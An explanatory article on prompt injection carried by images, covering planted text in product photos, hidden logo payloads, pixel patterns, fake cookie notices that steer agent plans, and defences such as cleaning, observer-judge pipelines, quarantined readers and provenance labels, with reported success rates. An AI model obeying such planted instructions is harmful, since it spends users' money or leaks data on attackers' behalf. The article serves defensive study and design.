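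Cleaning only the product photos on a shop page lowered accuracy about as much as cleaning the whole page, because the agent's choice depended on the photos, one of which the attacker had altered.

Lin and colleagues tested altered pixels, not written commands. A cleaner that leaves a product label readable would presumably leave a seller's card readable too, so it could complement a text filter but not replace one.

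### Redrawing the background

The logos that Sun and colleagues hid in generated pictures were faint, but they had a recognizable shape, which made them more likely than a pixel pattern to survive ordinary processing. They worked best in smooth, plain backgrounds. The researchers based their defence on this and did not try to recognize each logo:

1. A segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions, finds the smooth background and marks it with a mask.
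2. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, redraws the marked area. Its request is a general one to clean and restyle the picture, so it doesn't need to know what might be hidden there.
3. The software keeps the subject and sends the cleaned picture to the image editor.

The defence counted as successful if a vision-language model found no logo afterwards. It succeeded in 87.4% of cases when a dishonest service had hidden the logo and in 92.3% when a compromised generator had. When the dishonest service used stronger and more visible marks, the success rate fell to 81.4%.

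Sun and colleagues suggest that Apple had the lowest rate because the editor sometimes draws its logo without any hint, which implies that they checked the pictures after editing. If so, the 87.4% should be compared with a baseline, because 55.6% of edited pictures had no logo even without the defence. The defence would then have cut the share with a logo from 44.4% to 12.6%, a relative drop of a little over 70%.

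The cleaned pictures matched their text descriptions about as well as before, as measured by CLIP, but this doesn't show whether the background stayed accurate. A new wall in a hotel photo could misrepresent the room, though one behind a teapot may not matter to a buyer.

A payload on the subject, such as a line of text on the teapot itself, would survive because the defence does not redraw the subject. A card on the shelf might survive too, since the method is meant to preserve high-contrast patterns, and black letters on white card are high-contrast. Redrawing the subject as well could change the product the buyer wants to see. Sun and colleagues tested only logos, with an image editor as the downstream model, so the effect on written instructions to an agent is unknown.

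### Which of these defences have faced adaptive attacks?

Most of the tests, including those by Cheng, Chen, Lu, Syed, Sun and their colleagues and the April 2026 study of degraded pictures, used attacks that took no account of the defence. Balakrishnan and Mendapara later made some blurred requests readable to models again, but they changed the pixels after the blurring. An attacker would have to change the picture before the agent's software blurs it, which may be harder.

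Lin and colleagues tested cleaning against adaptive attacks. The attacker had access to the agent's model, the exact page and the defence, and calculated the pattern to survive the cleaning. The table shows how often the agent still chose the right product on the same 60 pages.

| Defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Attacker knows the defence | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
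| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% | 3.0 points |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% | 3.4 points |
| Diffusion cleaning | 87.5% | 57.5% | 3.0 points |
| Diffusion cleaning with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% | 5.3 points |

Compression and noise lost most of their effectiveness, while diffusion cleaning remained more effective, especially with more noise. A better attack could lower the last two results further, but few sellers would know as much as this attacker did.

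Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on warnings and detectors. For each defence, a language model revised the pop-up's text and appearance over up to ten attempts, using the defence's responses to guide its changes. One of the detectors, SnapGuard, combines OCR with a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity. Adaptation raised the success rate of attacks on a browser agent protected by SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6%. The original 15.9% had also made SnapGuard look more effective than it was, because nearly all its alarms came from the complexity measure, which reacted to plain borders in the screenshots.

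Worked examples of how to handle suspicious pages limited the success rate of attacks on the screenshot-only agent to 36.9%, but adapting the attacks raised it to 69.8%. Adapting the attacks made little difference against most of the other warnings and detectors, because at least 87% of the original attacks had already succeeded against them.

The researchers then retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It stopped every attack in the test, but the test appears to have used the original pop-ups, not ones adapted to the retrained detector. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on harmless pop-up pages from 1.1% for both agents to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the browser agent.

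## Can an agent be built so that a picture has no authority over it?

A shopping agent that ignored all text in pictures would ignore a card in a teapot photo telling it to add gift wrapping, but it would also miss a label in the photo warning that the glaze is unsafe for food. The problem is more serious for a car or a robot, which has to obey a genuine road sign and ignore a planted one. The April 2026 study *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* calls this problem trust boundary confusion.

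One of its examples is a sign with the words "turn right". The sign may lead a car around a roadblock, mark a car park that the driver doesn't want, or send the car off a cliff. The three cases differ in who put the sign there and why, and the pixels don't contain that information.

### Genuine warnings and planted ones

The researchers built agents on seven models and gave each agent a user's request and a picture with added text, which was either helpful or misleading. Some agents edited photos. Their helpful text was a copyright notice or a request to leave the picture alone, and their misleading text was a request for a different or an unsafe edit. Other agents planned a household robot's actions. Their helpful text could be a warning that the microwave was out of order, and their misleading text could be an instruction to throw the user's credit card in the bin.

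An agent counted as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's instructions than to the user's request. The main tests therefore measure whether the agent read the text and planned to obey it, but not whether it then acted. The table gives results without the researchers' defence and then with it.

| Model | Followed misleading text | Followed helpful text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
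| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% → 0.7% | 2.0% → 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, but it also ignored more than 96% of the genuine warnings. It would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only attacks. Most of the models could read the added text when asked to, so an inability to read it doesn't explain the ignored warnings.

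The defence splits the work between three calls to a model. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the picture. A judge compares the list with the user's request and decides whether the text is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to change the task. A planner then follows the text if the judge finds it legitimate, and the user's request if not.

Both the observer and the judge are necessary. With the observer alone, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5% with no defence. The modality gap probably explains this, since the observer turns text in the image into ordinary text. With the judge alone, Gemini ignored nearly all the helpful text.

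Misleading text rarely worked on the undefended agents, so most of the improvement in the table comes from better handling of genuine warnings. A harder test on GPT-4o used seven ways of presenting the planted text. The most effective one succeeded 28.7% of the time without the defence and 0.7% with it. Across all seven, the defended agent followed misleading text in at most 5.3% of cases and helpful text in at least 80.7%.

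The researchers also tried the system on physical and realistic scenes. A robot arm stopped when a handwritten note warned of wet paint on a toy, and it ignored an irrelevant phrase in a nearby artwork. A simulated drone rejected a rooftop because people were standing there, even though a sign declared it safe. The judge could compare the sign's text with the rest of the picture, but it would have nothing to compare with the text on a card about gift wrapping.

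When the judge accepts a piece of text, the planner sets the user's request aside and acts on the text alone. This is sensible when a road is closed, but a wrong verdict gives planted text more authority than it would otherwise have. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to fool both the observer and the judge, but they didn't adapt the seven kinds of planted text to the defence, so it is unclear how hard that would be.

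The defence was much weaker against calculated pixel patterns. When the attacker knew the Qwen model's internals, misleading patterns succeeded 85% to 94% of the time without the defence and 34% to 56% of the time with it.

### Turning untrusted text into pictures

Another approach leaves the judgement to the model but makes untrusted content less persuasive. *Render Before Reading*, the September 2026 paper in which Zhang and colleagues measured the modality gap, uses that gap in a defence called Pictionary. The agent's software draws every outside document and tool result as black text on a white background, and the model receives only the picture. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text. The software doesn't search for attacks or remove anything, so the model can still use the content.

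The researchers tested Pictionary against three kinds of adaptive attack. In one, a program used reinforcement learning to find which additions to an attack worked. In another, an AI agent proposed attacks and revised them after seeing the results. In the third, seven human experts worked on attacks for 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000.

The researchers then pooled all the attacks and tried each one on six models, using banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

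| Model | Untrusted content as text | Untrusted content as a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Pictionary helped the smaller Claude and GPT models a great deal but did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, barely improved. Their percentages fit a total of 42 cases, which would mean each model improved by one case.

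In a separate comparison on documents, three attacks succeeded on GPT-5.4 mini in 82.1% of cases without a defence. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to delete injected instructions, cut this to 32.1%, and Pictionary cut it to 3.6%. The attacks weren't adapted to each defence, so the ranking might change against an attacker who did adapt.

How much Pictionary lowers an agent's success rate depends on the task. On customer-service tasks, success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points across three models. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software bugs, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65.0%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66.0% to 56.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66.0% to 57.0%. To change a line of code, the agent has to reproduce the original exactly, and one misread character can make the edit fail. Companies also charge more for an image of text than for the text itself, although total costs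 at most doubled in the tests.

Zhang and colleagues state that Pictionary offers no protection against attacks that begin as images. The text on a card in a generated teapot photo is already part of an image, which is the form Pictionary would convert it to, and so is everything an agent sees in a screenshot. Pictionary can still protect the text around a picture, such as a listing's description, so a seller who could put instructions in either place would no longer gain by choosing the text. But this only makes instructions in the description as weak as those in the photo, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite shows that instructions in images can still be highly effective. Training models to follow instructions in pictures would make them more effective.

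### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also rely on training their models to rank sources of instructions. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. The *Model Spec* puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Tool results, quoted text and images come last.

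The model is supposed to apply the ranking in two steps. It first collects possible instructions from the *Model Spec* and from the plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with a higher source, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like a mistake. The model should exclude the card in the teapot photo at the first step, because text in an image isn't a possible instruction unless someone with authority has made it one.

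The model only learns to behave as if it had followed these steps, so it may fail on a picture unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI tries to reduce such failures with adversarial training. An automated attacker called GPT-Red produces injections, and the model learns to resist them while still completing the user's task.

Where the picture appears in the conversation may also matter. Chen and colleagues put their pictures in the user's message, where they triggered a tool call in 47% of trials on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers suspect that the pictures would work less well in a tool result, but didn't test this.

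### What developers published in 2026

Developers now report how often prompt injection succeeds against their models, and resistance improved considerably during 2026. The results Anthropic published in February for Claude Opus 4.6 varied greatly by task. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts when the model worked as a coding agent. When it operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

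If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The much slower rise means repeated attacks failed in some of the test situations and succeeded early in others.

Attack success rates are far lower for Claude Opus 5, a later model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of 2% or 3%. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use among the model's largest safety gains.

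Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections by OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. That cuts failures from about 38 to about 2 in 1,000. At the lower rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

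None of these headline figures measures image-borne injection separately. The computer-use results come closest, since agents that operate a screen usually see it as a picture. Anthropic groups its tests by the kind of work the agent does, so they don't separate an instruction in a photo from one in page text. OpenAI's separate image tests for GPT-6 Astra measure whether the model refuses a user's harmful requests, not whether it resists prompt injection.

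The headline figures also don't distinguish generated pictures from other material, so they don't show whether either company tested generated pictures. A model could pass a test made up mostly of malicious web pages and still follow instructions on a card in a retouched product photo.

### Keeping the planner away from the picture

A design that doesn't depend on the model's judgement can give a firmer guarantee. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models, one that plans and acts and one that reads untrusted material. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts:

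- The planner sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
- The reader, which the designers call quarantined, processes untrusted content but cannot use tools or change the plan.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, makes the tool calls and tags each value with its source.
- Policies, also ordinary software, check the tags before each tool call and can block it.

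Suppose the buyer asks such an agent for the cheapest blue teapot. The planner hasn't seen any listings and might write this plan:

1. Search the shop for teapots.
2. Take each price from the shop's own price field.
3. Ask the reader whether the teapot in each photo is blue, and accept only "yes" or "no".
4. Choose the cheapest teapot with a "yes".
5. Show the buyer the item, any extras and the total.
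6. If the buyer approves, order that item with no extras.

The reader sees the card about gift wrapping and might try to obey it. But the reader can only answer "yes" or "no", and the plan contains no step that adds gift wrapping, so no wording on the card can get it added.

The protection is weaker if the plan also requires a description of the teapot, since the reader could copy the card's words into that description. The interpreter would tag the description as from the seller's photo. A policy could then let the agent show it to the buyer, but not use it to fill in an order option or write a message to someone else.

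A picture can still cause a wrong purchase in this design. If a mark in the photo makes the reader call a green teapot blue, the agent may order it. The design protects the control flow (which actions the agent can take and in what order), but it doesn't guarantee that the data are true.

Policies also have to let sellers' data influence purchases, because the seller supplied most of what the agent knows about the teapot, and the agent couldn't buy anything without using such data. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), designers still need principled rules for when to relax a label without losing the protection. In the example, the seller's photo may help decide which teapot the agent buys, but not what else goes in the basket.

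The design doesn't work for some requests. If a user photographs a page of instructions and asks the agent to carry them out, the planner can't write the steps until it has read the page. The user has given the picture authority over the plan, so an agent that kept the two separate couldn't do what the user asked.

### The same design for an agent that uses a screen

The teapot plan relies on tools whose effects are clear, such as one that places an order. An agent that operates a screen mostly clicks and types, and what a click does depends on what is under the pointer. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before each step, while CaMeL's planner never sees the screen.

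Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, dealt with this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. For example, the plan may include one set of steps for when a login page appears and another for when it doesn't. While the plan runs, a quarantined vision-language model describes the screen or finds a button, another model checks the description against the plan, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of a typical plan never ran, because it covered situations that didn't arise.

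The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but this figure counts a task as a success if any of five plans worked. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved on its own, a single plan succeeded in 28.4% of cases and at least one of five in 56.9%. Someone using the agent to buy a teapot would want it to work the first time, because they couldn't safely let it place five trial orders.

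The agent can generate plans for the same task in parallel because they don't depend on each other. The best single plan would be easier to pick if the software could predict which one will work. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. Foerster and colleagues expect performance to improve with better models because it depended mainly on the planner.

An attacker can't add a step to the plan but may be able to choose which existing branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Most of their plans included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so they put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website.

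The researchers tried two checks. The first compared the model's answer with the page's code, which stopped the fake notice in one type of advertisement but not in another. The second used independent models to confirm the answer, but it could not reliably separate fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate steps. Calculated pixel changes in an advertisement got past both checks, even when the researchers made them strict enough to raise many false alarms. Product photos might work too, since a seller controls the photo in a listing much as an advertiser controls a banner, but the experiments used only advertisements.

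These tests ran without policies, which are hard to apply to a click. But the plan exists before the agent starts, so a person or another program can inspect it. A bank transfer in a plan to buy a teapot, for example, would be suspicious.

### Labels that follow the words out of the picture

Tracking sources works only if the label showing where content came from survives when the content changes form. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) tested a case where the label is lost in *Agentic AI Defense*. They hid instructions in the data of a company logo in an email signature. The logo looked normal, and a scanner that searched the email for suspicious text found nothing. When a tool extracted the hidden text, one agent passed it to others, which treated it as an ordinary message from another agent.

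Their defence labels the text as untrusted at the moment of extraction. It covers tools that recover hidden data and also tools that transcribe visible lettering. The rule is

label(result) = untrusted, if the tool extracts concealed or pictured content or any of its inputs is untrusted

The software between the agents and their tools signs each label with a secret key that the agents don't have. It also keeps its own record of what has entered each conversation. Before allowing a sensitive action, such as sending an email or exporting passwords, it checks this record rather than relying on the agent to report where the data came from. A compromised agent therefore can't get an action approved by presenting a valid label that belongs to something else.

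The researchers tested 24 instructions with three ways of hiding them. All the attacks succeeded without a defence, 62.5% succeeded against a keyword scanner, and none succeeded against the label-based defence. The wording of an instruction made no difference to the label-based defence, because the software never judged it. The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through that software, and the strict version allowed only 67% of legitimate tasks to finish. Adding a logged procedure for approving particular content raised this to 100%.

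When the agent's own model looks at the teapot photo, no extraction tool runs, so nothing triggers the label. To apply the rule, the software would have to label the photo on arrival and treat whatever the model concludes from it as untrusted. An edited photo would also need to inherit the label of the seller's original, and a generated one the label of any outside text in the request. An agent that files generated pictures under the user's name, as one existing system does, would lose the label when it files them.

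### Limiting what the agent may do

If a picture influences an agent, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs for the task and having ordinary software check each tool call against the user's permissions. It also recommends human approval for payments, data exports, password use and destructive operations.

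Some products already include such limits. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes Lockdown Mode, which restricts or switches off risky features such as web browsing so that an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. ChatGPT also shows an "Elevated Risk" label before some actions, such as opening external links.

In the teapot example, the shop could give the agent a purchasing tool that accepts an item number and a maximum price but no extras. Even if the agent then obeyed the card completely, it could not order gift wrapping with that tool. Asking the buyer to approve the order is less certain to help, because a person who sees only the total may not notice a small extra charge.

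### What a provenance mark can establish

Provenance marks show where a picture came from. C2PA, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record to an image file. The record can include which camera or program made the picture and how someone later edited it. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, ties the record to that version, so the check fails if someone changes the file without updating the record. Google's SynthID instead puts an invisible signal in the pixels.

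Neither mark shows whether an agent can safely follow the words in the picture. Suppose the marketplace's editor brightens the teapot photo, leaves the card in place and signs the result. The signature correctly shows that the marketplace's editor produced the file, but the request on the card still came from the seller. The signature would be just as valid if the marketplace had its editor add the card.

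A missing provenance mark doesn't mean a picture is dangerous. Many cameras and generators don't add one, and a website can remove a C2PA record by saving a new copy of the picture without it. SynthID's signal can survive such copying, but detecting it doesn't show whether the words in the picture came from the person who requested the picture, a source photo or the generator itself.

The marks are more useful as evidence for a system that tracks sources. The agent's software could use valid C2PA records to detect that photos in two listings came from the same editor, and an investigator could use them to find out which program last changed a photo. The software should still label the photo as untrusted, because identifying a picture's maker doesn't give that maker permission to spend the buyer's money.
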